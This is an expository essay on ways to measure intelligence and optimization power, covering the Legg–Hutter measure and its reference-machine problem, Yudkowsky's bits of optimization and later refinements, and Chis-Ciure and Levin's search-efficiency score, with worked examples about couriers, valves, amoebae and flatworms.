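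Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, leave AIXI unchanged but give 99.9% of the weight to a task in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also prove that for any computable policy, even "do nothing", there is a machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as we like.

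Leike and Hutter's proof uses what they call a dogmatic prior, which gives a lot of weight to a task that behaves normally while the solver follows a chosen policy but gives no reward after any deviation. A version of AIXI with this prior will follow the policy unless the policy's expected future reward is already very low. If the policy predicts only one bit in three correctly, AIXI will too, and it will do worse than random guessing. Leike and Hutter conclude that scores on the Legg–Hutter measure are "entirely subjective".

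Machines like these are obviously contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a definition of a natural machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive a definition from how easily different machines can simulate each other, but the probability distribution he needed does not exist. We could instead require a short translator to and from some ordinary machine, though we would still have to choose that machine.

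The same paper also shows that weights can't be avoided. If two policies ever act differently, there is a computable task that gives one of them the full reward from that moment on and gives the other nothing. So no policy does at least as well as another on every computable task and better on some. AIXI, for example, can be ranked above "do nothing" only by choosing weights.

### Sampling the tasks

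Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accepted that bad reference machines exist and tried a plain one. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), avoids having to find L(μ) by generating programs at random, bit by bit. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of being produced, so simple tasks turn up more often and a plain average of the results already includes the weights.

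The tasks were programs in a version of BF, a language with eight commands, plus an added command for producing random symbols. Any program that needed more than 1,000 computing steps to respond to an action was thrown out, because it might never finish. A random bit in each program determined whether the signs of all its rewards were reversed, so a solver acting at random would score zero on average.

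Legg and Veness tested most of their solvers on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 turns per task, the scores were in the order they expected. From lowest to highest, the solvers were random actions, a program that repeated whichever action had the best average reward, three versions of Q-learning (a standard method for learning which actions bring reward in which situations), and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. In shorter runs, MC-AIXI did worse relative to the others, apparently because it was slow to learn its more complex model of the task. The other solvers stayed in the same order. The results were much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols from 5 to 2, 10 or 20, or swapped the positions of the reward and the observation.

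This is some evidence that a simple reference machine, chosen without any intention to rig the result, can rank learning programs sensibly. The evidence is limited because Legg and Veness tried only one machine with minor variations, tested only programs, and counted a ranking as sensible if it matched the one they had expected. They mention a related test by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than a simple form of Q-learning. The tasks in that test had between three and nine states with random connections, and Legg and Veness suspect that such patterns suit algorithms better than people. If they are right, the result reflects the choice of tasks at least as much as people's ability.

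Legg and Veness acknowledged that a machine's design favours some solvers. Tasks involving lists have short descriptions on a machine that resembles the programming language Lisp, so they count for more, while a machine that resembles Prolog gives more weight to tasks with logical rules. If evaluators want a complex machine, they recommend modelling it on the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and some elementary physics, so that each challenge is about as likely in the test as it is in life.

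### Weighting by what a solver is likely to meet

An evaluator who wants the weights to match real life can also set them directly, without designing a machine to produce them. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed this in 2010 under the name "pragmatic general intelligence". As Goertzel (2021) restates it in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, a solver's score is its expected performance when its goals and environments are drawn from two stated probability distributions. Performance on each goal is measured over whatever period is natural for that goal. If snow falls on 10% of days and a fifth of a courier's orders are urgent, urgent deliveries in snow get a weight of 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. A second version also adjusts for how much computation the solver used.

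Suppose routing program A scores 0.95 on clear days and 0.2 in snow, while program B scores 0.85 and 0.8. In a town with snow on 10% of days, A averages 0.875 and B averages 0.845. In the mountains, with snow on 40% of days, A averages 0.65 and B averages 0.83. The ranking reverses, as it did for X and Y at the start, but this time we know why. A courier firm can also look up the number of snowy days, whereas it couldn't use any record to choose a reference machine.

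A solver built for a particular environment can beat a theoretically perfect one there. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of Google's self-driving system, which would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. But nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start with no knowledge of roads, while Google's system already has a good deal. Hibbard had earlier suggested a compromise that keeps some of Legg and Hutter's generality. He would write the tasks in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, so that similar actions tend to have similar results, as they do in the physical world. He would also set a minimum and a maximum program length, to prevent a handful of very short programs from dominating the score.

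The best-known weighting of this practical kind comes from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) recounts his proposal that human-level AI would have to be able to automate most of the tasks that people do for pay. This weighting suits an employer or an economist, but it leaves out unpaid tasks such as raising one's own children. It also gives an ant colony a score close to zero, which is correct as a measure of paid work but doesn't help a biologist study the colony's abilities.

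Weighting tasks by likelihood gives rare events almost no weight. A pilot may never face an engine fire in her career, but passengers care a lot about how well she would handle one. To correct for this, the evaluator can multiply the probability of each task by the harm that failing at it would cause. This requires estimates of harm, and people who agree about the probabilities may well disagree about those estimates.

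A bigger difficulty arises when the solvers live in different environments. An ant colony beats a vaccine team if we weight tasks by how likely the colony is to meet them, but loses if we use the team's likelihoods instead. Goertzel's definition gives a clear answer under either weighting but doesn't help us choose between the weightings.

### The case against a single number

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think there is no right way to choose and weight tasks. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but think any way of adding up results from different tasks is arbitrary. They argue that if an evaluator sorted all cognitive tasks into types, weighted each type and calculated that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, there would always be another scheme that is about as plausible and gives a very different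 number.

They call AI a "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses don't come in the combinations we know from people. A system may be far better than any human at one task and then make an error that hardly any human would make. The choice of weights matters more when abilities don't go together. Suppose that scores at route planning and fault-finding, the two tasks from the start of this section, are equally spread out and correlate at 0.8 across solvers. The totals under the 0.7/0.3 weights and the swapped weights then correlate at 0.97, so the choice hardly affects anyone's rank. If the two abilities are unrelated, the correlation between the totals falls to 0.72, and if the abilities correlate at −0.4, it falls to 0.46. IQ testers can worry less about weights because people's scores on different mental tests correlate, but an evaluator who compares people with software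 and ant colonies can't assume that scores will correlate.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think any list of tasks we are likely to draw up will favour us. People can pursue their goals in only a narrow range of places, and would fail almost at once in the deep sea or interstellar space. People also can't detect electric fields in water. Blaming a language model for being helpless in a desert without a power supply would be like a dolphin blaming us for poor echolocation.

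Some people go further and reject the comparison itself. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two camps without joining either. Realists believe intelligence is one universal capacity that science can discover and that we can use to rank all systems. Pluralists believe there are many kinds of intelligence with no common scale, each inseparable from the setting in which it developed. On this analysis, the weighted sum in the Legg–Hutter formula is realist, because adding up results from different environments assumes they are comparable.

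Pluralists use the example of the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking the distances and directions it has travelled. This method works very well in a featureless desert but would be disastrous in a forest. A realist can reply that ants and people solve the same problem, path planning, in different ways. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a description human observers impose, and that the ant and the person face different problems because they are different creatures in different surroundings.

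Oldenburg and colleagues point out a problem with this position. If every way of coping that works in its own setting counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They also describe positions in between, in which someone can believe in many separate kinds of intelligence and still make limited comparisons, such as "better at this task".

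A measure of goal-attainment ability can compare ants and people without a natural scale that covers both, as long as somebody states a purpose and derives the weights from it. For example, a farmer who wants aphids off her beans can compare ladybirds, a spraying machine and a hired worker. She might give 80% of the weight to the share of aphids removed and 20% to the share of plants left undamaged, because that is roughly what each is worth to her at harvest. It makes no difference to her whether the ladybirds are solving the same problem as the worker. She imposed the description "aphid control" on all three because that is what she wants to know about.

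The farmer has chosen her weights openly, so others can dispute them. A neighbour who sells to an organic market can keep her measurements and change the weights. That isn't possible with a score whose weights come from an unexplained list of tasks or from the design of a reference machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest, which is close to asking for a stated purpose. They would still object, rightly, that a single number throws away a lot of information, so the farmer should publish the separate results next to the total. Those results can also show generality, meaning how consistently a solver succeeds on tasks up to its own level of difficulty, which a weighted average hides.

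However, the reply supports only the claim that the ladybirds are better for this farm, not that they are more able in general. Stating a purpose also doesn't guarantee honesty, since a company can test its product first and then choose a purpose that makes the product look good. Evaluators can guard against this by fixing the purpose and the weights before anyone sees the results.

Evaluators also don't need to pretend that the weights are exact. Suppose a firm needs both route planning and fault-finding, and its managers agree only that route planning is between 60% and 80% of the work. X beats Y by 0.66 to 0.54 at 60% and by 0.78 to 0.52 at 80%, so X is the better choice whichever manager is right. If their estimates ran from 30% to 60%, the range would include 43%, where the two solvers tie, and the evaluator should report that the ranking depends on how much of the work is route planning,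 which the managers have not settled.

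## Scoring a result by how unlikely it would be by chance

An evaluator has to put the results of different tasks in the same unit before weighting them. We can't average litres of water pumped with grams of sugar carried home. Utilities, numbers that express how much a solver values each outcome, don't provide a common unit because their scale is arbitrary. Adding 3 to every utility doesn't change what the solver prefers, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), but it does raise the solver's average.

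Yudkowsky's own unit is improbability, which he explains in two other essays from 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. A solver's optimization power is how unlikely a result at least as good would be if nothing were steering towards it. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the possible outcomes.
2. Rank them by the solver's preferences.
3. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one the solver obtained, including that one.
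4. Divide by the total number of outcomes.
5. Take the negative base-2 logarithm, which gives a score in bits.

Suppose a waterworks has ten valves, each either open or closed. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible settings, and an engineer wants the one that delivers the most water. If she finds the fourth best, a setting picked at random would do at least as well with probability 4/1,024, or 1/256, so she scores 8 bits. The best setting would score 10. Each extra bit halves the probability of doing as well by chance, and a score of 20 bits means a probability of about one in a million.

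The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, since most real achievements are far less likely than one in a trillion by chance. It also lets us add scores on independent tasks. If the engineer scores 8 bits on the valves and 3 bits on an unrelated task, the joint result has a chance of 1/256 × 1/8, or 1/2,048, which is 11 bits.

None of the steps refers to what is inside the solver, and Yudkowsky applies the idea to natural selection as well as to minds. A result that is very unlikely under random shuffling shows only that some other process was at work, and natural selection is such a process. Yudkowsky therefore denies that the idea helps creationists, who argue that shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit.

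### What counts as one outcome

The score depends on how finely the evaluator describes the outcomes. Suppose the four best valve settings spill no water, but each of the other 1,020 could flood any one of 16 cellars, and the evaluator lists each possible flood as a separate outcome. There are now 1,020 × 16 + 4 = 16,324 outcomes. The engineer's score rises to about 12 bits, although she has turned the same valves and delivered the same water. Splitting each of the four good outcomes into 16 variants instead would make the share of good outcomes 64 in 1,084 and lower her score to about 4 bits.

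Two engineers at the same waterworks would rank in the same order under any of these counts, because the better outcome always has fewer outcomes at or above it. The choice of count matters when we compare bits from different tasks, which is why we wanted a common unit. An engineer's 12 bits and an ant colony's 10 may differ only because somebody described the engineer's possible failures in more detail.

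Many tasks have no obvious total to divide by. Tim Tyler, a frequent critic of the measure, gave the example of compressing the human genome in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*. Searching among programs smaller than 10 gigabytes is probably just as hard as searching among programs smaller than 1 gigabyte. But the larger set contains so many more programs that the same solution would score about 72 billion bits more.

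Outcomes on a continuous scale raise a similar problem, because there can be several ways to spread the chances evenly. *Measuring intelligence and reverse-engineering goals* mentions Bertrand's paradox in a related argument. In its classic form, we draw a random chord of a circle and ask how likely it is to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint. A solver that had to draw a chord that long would score 1.6, 1 or 2 bits respectively.

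### Replacing the count with probabilities

Yudkowsky's essay allows for weighting outcomes by their probability in the absence of optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposals, puts this into the definition:

optimization power = −log₂(default probability of a result at least as good)

The default distribution gives the probability of each outcome if the solver does nothing or takes a default action. If the default is to set every valve at random, each setting has a probability of 1/1,024, however many cellars the evaluator lists. The 16 floods together have only the probability of their setting, so the engineer's score returns to 8 bits.

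Someone still has to choose the default, and the score depends on that choice. Suppose an old regulator brings the waterworks to one of the four best settings a quarter of the time when nobody touches the valves. The engineer then scores 2 bits against a default of doing nothing, but 8 against random valve-turning. People judging by intuition tend to use whatever solution seems obvious to them as the default. Yudkowsky thinks this is one reason people say AI has made no progress, since they give a machine no credit for solutions they find easy. One commenter on the 2023 review called finding the default distribution "the entire problem". For example, a taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, but a default distribution that reflects this already contains most of what we wanted to know about how hard the task is.

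*How to measure optimisation power* (2012) asks what "a million random tries" means. A try could be a random arrangement of atoms, as in Yudkowsky's example of a Toyota Corolla, which has roughly 10²⁹ of them. Someone who rearranged them at random once every Planck interval, a tiny fraction of a second, would wait many times the age of the universe to get even a wheeled wagon. But a try could also be a rearrangement of the parts in the car's air conditioner, which has only thousands of possible configurations. If one in 4,096 works, a mechanic who finds it scores 12 bits. Counting arrangements of atoms would give her a far higher score for the same repair.

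The most useful reading of "chance" in practice is random action with the solver's controls, because an evaluator can sometimes carry it out. A machine turning the valves at random, with a 1 in 256 chance on each try, would need 589 tries to have a 90% chance of matching the engineer, or about 49 hours at five minutes per try. *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* uses a similar quantity, the time a uniformly random policy takes to reach the goal with a given probability. *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) bases a measure of search efficiency on the resources a random walk would use. Real tries may not be independent, though, because a bad setting could burst a pipe and change the situation for the next try.

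Commenters also disagreed about whether the score describes the solver or the person doing the scoring. Someone who understood a solver completely would never be surprised by its results, so the solver might seem to have no optimization power for that person. The reply was that the surprise is hypothetical, because the score depends on how likely the result would be if there were no optimizer.

A comment on *Optimisation Measures* (2023), the sequel to the review, gives an example of why the default is hard to specify. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, and the default is a driver who turns at random at every junction. To construct that default, you have to disregard your friend's skill but keep everything else you know about the trip, so you must already know which part of the world is the agent. This is a good objection to using the measure to discover agents,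 but it matters less to an evaluator who has already decided who the solver is and can specify what driving at random means.

### Value and luck

Optimization power doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. The engineer's fourth-best setting scores 8 bits and the best scores 10, whether the best delivers 1% more water or ten times as much. *How to measure optimisation power* gives the example of an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, which would be no reason to fear the AI. One reply was that the task determines how much value extra bits add. If half of all solutions achieve at least 99% of the possible value, one bit is enough to get there and another hundred add almost nothing. That is a fair defence of bits as a measure of rarity, but people who want to know what a solver can do for them usually care about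 value too.

A lucky result also scores as well as a reliable one. If 256 people set the valves blindfolded, we should expect one of them to score 8 bits or more. Repeating the task will usually show who was lucky, but the evaluator must average the scores instead of adding them up. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* noted that a machine that solves an eight-state puzzle twice would score 3 bits the first time and a total of 6 after the second, without becoming any stronger. Averages also need a correction, because someone setting the ten valves at random would average about 1.4 bits rather than zero if no two settings tied.

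Averaging bits can rank the worse solver higher. *Optimisation Measures* gives a counterexample with three outcomes, adapted here to couriers. Suppose that by default a courier is equally likely to deliver 0, 3 or 4 parcels. Courier A always delivers 3. Courier B delivers 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. A result of 3 or better has a default probability of 2/3, so A scores 0.58 bits. B scores 1.58 bits on good days and 0 on bad ones, which averages 0.79. B therefore scores higher than A despite delivering fewer parcels on average. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that if we can only rank outcomes, we can combine results over time only by picking a quantile, such as the median or the worst, and that the choice of quantile is arbitrary.

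An obvious fix is to include utilities. The 2023 review tried scoring a result by the share of the default expected utility, measured from the worst outcome, that comes from results at least as good. With one unit of utility per parcel, A scores 0 and B averages 0.40, so B still scores higher. The scores also depend on the worst outcome even if it never happens. Adding an outcome worth −1,000 with a probability of zero changes A's score to 0.58 and B's to 0.79, about the same as without utilities.

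The review also considers a method by John Wentworth that converts utilities into probabilities. Each extra unit of expected utility becomes one extra bit, so the score depends on the unit. A solver would score 100 times as many bits for the same gain if it were measured in cents instead of dollars.

*Optimisation Measures* goes on to prove that a certain set of reasonable requirements leaves very little choice. The score should change smoothly, stay the same when someone shifts or rescales the utilities, be zero when expected utility equals the default, and rise whenever expected utility rises. The score for an uncertain result should also be the average of the scores for its possible outcomes. Any measure that meets all of these requirements is just expected utility on a particular scale. For example, we can subtract the default average and divide by the difference between two fixed outcomes:

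score = (solver's average utility − default average utility) / (utility of outcome 1 − utility of outcome 2)

The default average for the couriers is 2.33 parcels. If the fixed outcomes are 4 parcels and 0, A scores (3 − 2.33)/4, or 0.17, and B scores (2 − 2.33)/4, or −0.08. This is a sensible score for one task, and it resembles the formula that Everitt and colleagues used for effort. But it no longer measures how unlikely a result would be by chance, and the evaluator has to choose the two fixed outcomes.

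Scott Garrabrant's proposal, in the same essay, still measures in bits but drops the requirement that a solver's score be the average of the scores of its results. The score is the size of the smallest change in the default probabilities that would produce an average at least as good as the solver's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. To match courier A's average of 3 parcels, the smallest change is from 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 to 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, which gives A 0.14 bits. Courier B did worse than the default, so a similar calculation for getting back to the default average gives him about −0.02. The ranking is now right, and rescaling the utilities doesn't affect it, but the scores still depend on the default distribution as much as before.

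### Comparing a solver with random policies

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment theory, applies the idea to policies instead of outcomes. For a fixed goal and task, her version asks what share of random policies would do at least as well on average:

score = −log₂(share of random policies with expected utility at least as high)

Yudkowsky had already suggested in *Optimization* counting the plans with equal or greater expected utility. Kosoy adds a rule for how likely each random policy is, but the measure is easier to follow if we start by counting every policy equally.

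Suppose a pump has three warning lamps that light up equally often, and a mechanic can respond to each with one of four repairs, only one of which is correct. The correct repair saves 6 hours of lost work for lamp 1, 3 hours for lamp 2 and 1 hour for lamp 3, while a wrong repair saves nothing. A policy assigns a repair to each lamp, so there are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, policies. A mechanic who is right about lamps 1 and 2 but wrong about lamp 3 saves an average of (6 + 3)/3, or 3 hours. Four policies do at least as well, since they must be right about lamps 1 and 2 but can assign any repair to lamp 3. A policy chosen at random therefore has a 4/64, or 1/16, chance of doing at least as well, which gives a score of −log₂(1/16), or 4 bits.

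| Lamps the mechanic gets right | Average hours saved | Policies at least as good | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3.3 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 and 2 | 3.0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 only | 2.0 | 16 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.3 | 19 | 1.8 |

Describing failures in more detail no longer affects the score, because it adds no policies and leaves the average hours unchanged. A lucky repair doesn't improve a mechanic's true average either, although an evaluator who has seen only a few repairs may misjudge that average. A solver with a higher average can never score lower, so courier B would no longer beat courier A. The amounts also matter more than before, so being right about lamp 1 alone beats being right about lamps 2 and 3. But the score still depends only on the order of the policies, so every score in the table would be the same if lamp 1 saved 60 hours instead of 6.

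This score has another form of the counting problem. Adding four useless repairs to the mechanic's options would increase the number of policies to 8 × 8 × 8, or 512, and a perfect mechanic would score 9 bits instead of 6.

Kosoy weights policies as Legg and Hutter weight tasks, by the length of the shortest program that describes them. A solver's score is then roughly the length of the shortest program that does at least as well. If the correct repair always has the same number as the lamp, the program might need only 5 bits. If the correct repairs are numbers 3, 1 and 4, the program has to list them and might need 9. A perfect mechanic would get about these scores, whereas counting all policies equally gives 6 bits in both cases.

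Kosoy's weighting helps with a puzzle that a reader put to Yudkowsky. Suppose one program has to output ten million identical bits, and another has to output ten million bits that form a pleasant song as an MP3 file. Only two outputs satisfy the first goal, so achieving it scores 9,999,999 bits. Many more outputs satisfy the second, so it scores lower, although it is much harder to achieve. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because we immediately see a short program for it, and that it would be harder than the song for a solver that had to submit random outputs to a tester. Kosoy's weighting takes the short program into account, so the first task scores very little and the song scores more.

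Like the Legg–Hutter measure, this score uses a prior that depends on a programming language, but the dependence is weaker here. If a 10-bit translator connects two languages in each direction, switching between them changes a score by at most 10 bits and can't reverse the order of two solvers on the same task. In the mechanic's case, a 10-bit change would exceed the difference between 5 and 9, but it would hardly matter for scores in the thousands. Exact scores generally can't be calculated for either measure.

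Kosoy's full definition doesn't need a stated goal. It subtracts the description lengths of the goal and of the solver's assumptions about the world from the score, which rules out the trivial goal of doing exactly what the system did. An evaluator who sets a goal in advance can skip this subtraction when comparing solvers on that task.

None of this measures how much work a task takes. An AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads can score only about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then searches the universe to make sure. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compared finding the number that gives a required sum with finding values that make a complicated logical formula true. A random guess can have the same chance of success in both tasks, but the first takes one subtraction, while nobody knows a fast method that always works for the second. Program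 length alone doesn't separate them either, because a program that tries every combination is short. Kosoy therefore has another version that also penalises computing time and memory. It penalises searching through all combinations of 50 bits about as much as writing 50 bits into the program, so the formula gets a much larger penalty than the subtraction.

Tyler had complained that exhaustive search would get a perfect score under Yudkowsky's measure, since it always finds the best outcome eventually. The reply was that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, so a search that runs out of time before achieving anything scores zero. Tyler largely accepted this, but pointed out that the same search would score differently after ten minutes and after ten years. An evaluator therefore has to state a time limit. The evaluator also has to state limits on other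 resources because, as the economist Robin Hanson objected, wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals.

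## Scoring a solver by how much search it saves

Besides limiting a solver's time and other resources, an evaluator can score the solver on how much of them it uses. The consciousness researcher Chis-Ciure and the biologist Levin do this with a number they call search efficiency, or K, which compares the resources used to reach a goal with what a blind search would use. They offer it as a measure of intelligence for anything from single cells to brains.

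They begin by describing the task as a problem space, an idea that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the 1970s to study how people and computers solve puzzles. Their version has five parts. For a robot looking for a parcel in a warehouse, they would be:

1. The states are the situations the solver can be in, such as the robot's possible positions. Some are starting points and some are goals.
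2. The operators are the steps from one state to another, such as rolling forward a metre. Each step has a cost in time, energy or some other unit.
3. The constraints rule out impossible steps, such as driving through a shelf.
4. The evaluation gives each state a value for the solver, which determines which states are goals.
5. The horizon is how many steps ahead the solver looks.

K is then the base-10 logarithm of a ratio:

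K = log₁₀(average cost of a blind search / average cost for the solver)

The blind searcher chooses each step at random, but it faces the same walls as the solver and uses the same charge for each move. Suppose it would use 10,000 units of battery charge on average to reach the parcel, and the robot uses 50. The blind searcher uses 200 times as much charge, so the robot's K is log₁₀ 200, or about 2.3. A solver no better than chance has a K of 0, and each extra point means a further tenfold reduction in the charge used.

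K is closely related to optimization power. If one blind try in 256 succeeds, a solver that succeeds on its first try has 8 bits of optimization power and a K of 2.4, which are the base-2 and base-10 logarithms of 256. The two measures are no longer equivalent when the solver needs many tries, because only K counts the tries.

### An amoeba following a chemical trail

Chis-Ciure and Levin's first example is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a soil amoeba about 10 micrometres across. It eats bacteria, and when they run out, the starving cells release cyclic AMP, a chemical that attracts other cells, as *Discrete Modeling of Amoeboid Locomotion and Chemotaxis in Dictyostelium discoideum* explains. An amoeba moves by pushing out bulges called pseudopods. *Navigation of Chemotactic Cells by Parallel Signaling to Pseudopod Persistence and Orientation* reports that these mostly alternate between left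 and right, and that the amoeba steers up a weak gradient by favouring one direction when it extends or retracts them.

In the model, the cell follows cyclic AMP for 100 micrometres to a patch of nutrients, although a real trail would more likely lead to other starving cells. The states are about 500 patches on the cell's surface. Each step is a new pseudopod about 3 micrometres long, and the cell extends one about every 15 seconds. The constraints are the tension of the cell's outer layer and the limited area of its membrane. The evaluation is the energy used per unit of distance. The horizon is one time step of 0.3 seconds, roughly how long cyclic AMP takes to diffuse across the cell.

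The calculation of K uses almost none of this, only two travel times. For the blind search, Chis-Ciure and Levin divide the square of the distance by a coefficient for how quickly wandering cells spread out. Other researchers had tracked real cells and found values of about 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute, so the blind trip takes between 100²/40 = 250 minutes and 100²/30 = 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. According to the paper, a cell that follows the gradient takes about 100 seconds, which makes it 150 to 200 times faster and gives a K of 2.2 to 2.3.

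Basing the blind searcher on measurements of real amoebae with nothing to follow is a strength of the method. Chis-Ciure and Levin also show that uncertainty about the coefficient changes K by less than 0.13, and that a common alternative formula, with 2 in the denominator, lowers K by 0.3.

The 100-second trip is harder to accept because it implies a speed of 60 micrometres a minute. *A Cytohesin Homolog in Dictyostelium Amoebae* reports about 10 micrometres a minute for normal cells moving towards cyclic AMP, and the model's own steps of 3 micrometres every 15 seconds add up to only 12. At 10 micrometres a minute the trip takes 600 seconds, which makes the saving over chance 25- to 33-fold rather than two hundred-fold, and K about 1.4 to 1.5.

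### A flatworm growing a new head

The second example is a planarian, a flatworm that can regrow its head. In *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria* (2019), Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues studied planarians in barium chloride, which blocks the channels that carry potassium in and out of cells. Within three days, about 83% of the worms lost their heads. They then grew new heads that tolerated barium, a process that took 37 days in all. After a month in fresh water they had lost the tolerance, so it was not a permanent genetic change. Levin had already used this case, without a formula, in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) as an example of an animal solving a problem that evolution had not prepared it for.

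Chis-Ciure and Levin describe a problem space of body plans, in which the steps are cell divisions, migrations and specialisations, and the evaluation is how far the worm's shape is from normal. But they calculate K in a different space, the possible combinations of gene activity. In the barium-tolerant heads, about 2,700 of the 138,026 known gene sequences (1.98%) had changed their activity. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires changing one particular set of ten. There are 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways of choosing ten genes from 2,700.

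They then imagine the roughly 100,000 stem cells in a headless fragment of the worm searching blindly. If each cell tried a new combination every time it divided, about every 30 hours, trying every combination would take 5.6 × 10²² rounds, or 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The real worm took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds. The ratio is about 2 × 10²¹, the "sextillion-fold" saving in the paper's abstract, so K is about 21.

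Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate very conservative. It is conservative in one respect, since drawing ten genes from all 138,026 sequences would give a K of about 38. But nobody measured the number ten, and the estimate depends almost completely on it. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects K.

| Solver and assumption | K |
|---|---|
| Amoeba, as published | 2.2–2.3 |
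| Amoeba moving at 10 micrometres a minute | 1.4–1.5 |
| Flatworm, ten genes out of 2,700, as published | 21 |
| Flatworm, two genes out of 2,700 | 0.1 |
| Flatworm, five genes out of 2,700 | 8.6 |
| Flatworm, twenty genes out of 2,700 | 44 |
| Flatworm, ten genes out of 132 | 8 |

The last row uses newer data. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, sequenced whole worms one at a time and found only 132 genes whose activity differed between barium-adapted worms and untouched ones. They point out that the 2019 study had not separated the effects of barium from those of growing a head. In the new data, 42 of the 132 genes had also changed in worms that regrew from tail pieces in plain water. Leaving those out lowers K to about 6.

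Oddly, a worm that responds more precisely gets a lower K. The candidate genes are the ones that changed in successful worms, so a more precise response leaves fewer candidates. If a worm changed exactly the ten genes it needed, there would be only one combination to try, and K would be negative. A baseline that depends on the solver's own behaviour can therefore give a better solver a lower score.

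The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If a million combinations worked, a blind search would find one a million times sooner and K would drop from 21 to 15. Of the 12 barium-adapted worms that Kapsetaki and colleagues compared, ten had similar gene activity and two formed a possible second group. This shows that the worms arrive at very few solutions, but not how many others would have worked.

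No one has watched a worm search, either. Sequencing kills the animal, so it shows each worm's final gene activity but not what the worm tried on the way. The worms were clones, and those living alone ended up with nearly the same gene activity as those in groups of 30. An efficient search could produce such uniform results, but so could an inherited response to a disrupted salt balance that happens to work against barium.

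### Comparing solvers on one problem and on different problems

Chis-Ciure and Levin write that K is "automatically normalized for task difficulty". If that were true, we could use K to compare a robot in a warehouse with a worm in barium.

Within one problem space, K does compare solvers fairly. Suppose a second robot uses 200 units of charge to reach the parcel. Its K is log₁₀(10,000/200), or 1.7, compared with 2.3 for the first robot. The difference of 0.6 is the logarithm of 200/50, and it would be the same if blind wandering cost a million units, because the blind cost appears in both scores and cancels:

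K₁ − K₂ = log₁₀(solver 2's cost / solver 1's cost)

An evaluator who only wants to rank solvers on one problem therefore doesn't need a blind baseline. *A Worldwide Competition to Compare the Speed and Chemotactic Accuracy* describes a 2014 race in which *Dictyostelium* and a line of human cells resembling white blood cells went through the same maze, so nobody had to work out how long a random cell would take. The human cells were the faster type, but the winner was an engineered strain of *Dictyostelium* that was better at finding the shortest path.

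When two solvers work on different problems, the difference between their K scores also depends on how long a blind search would take on each problem. A lock with three dials of ten digits each has 1,000 codes, so someone who tries codes at random, with repeats, needs 1,000 tries on average. Someone who knows the code needs one, which gives a K of 3. A lock with nine dials has a billion codes, so someone who knows the code gets a K of 9, even though both people only entered a code they knew. Someone who knows just six of the nine digits would need 1,000 tries on average, for a K of 6, which is still higher than the score of the person who opened the three-dial lock on the first try.

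The argument for normalization is that a blind search and the solver both need more search as the problem space grows. This works if the two amounts grow in proportion. Someone who can rule out nine tenths of the codes on any lock gets a K of 1 on every lock. But a good solver is valuable largely because the search it needs grows more slowly than a blind search does, so its K keeps rising with the size of the problem.

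K can also rise without any change in the solver's task. Suppose an amoeba in a narrow channel follows a gradient to a target 100 micrometres ahead, which takes it 10 minutes. With a wall directly behind the starting point, a blind amoeba would need about 143 minutes on average, so K is 1.2. If the wall is a millimetre further back, the blind amoeba can wander further in the wrong direction and needs about 3,000 minutes on average. K rises to 2.5, although the guided amoeba makes the same trip in the same time.

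So K doesn't justify ranking a flatworm above an amoeba. In the published figures, the worm took about 32,000 times as long as the amoeba to reach its goal. It gets the higher K only because its assigned blind baseline was more than 10²³ times as large as the amoeba's. If tolerance needed two genes instead of ten, the ranking would reverse. The figures can support only the claim that each solver did better than its own blind baseline, and for the worm even this depends on how many genes had to change.

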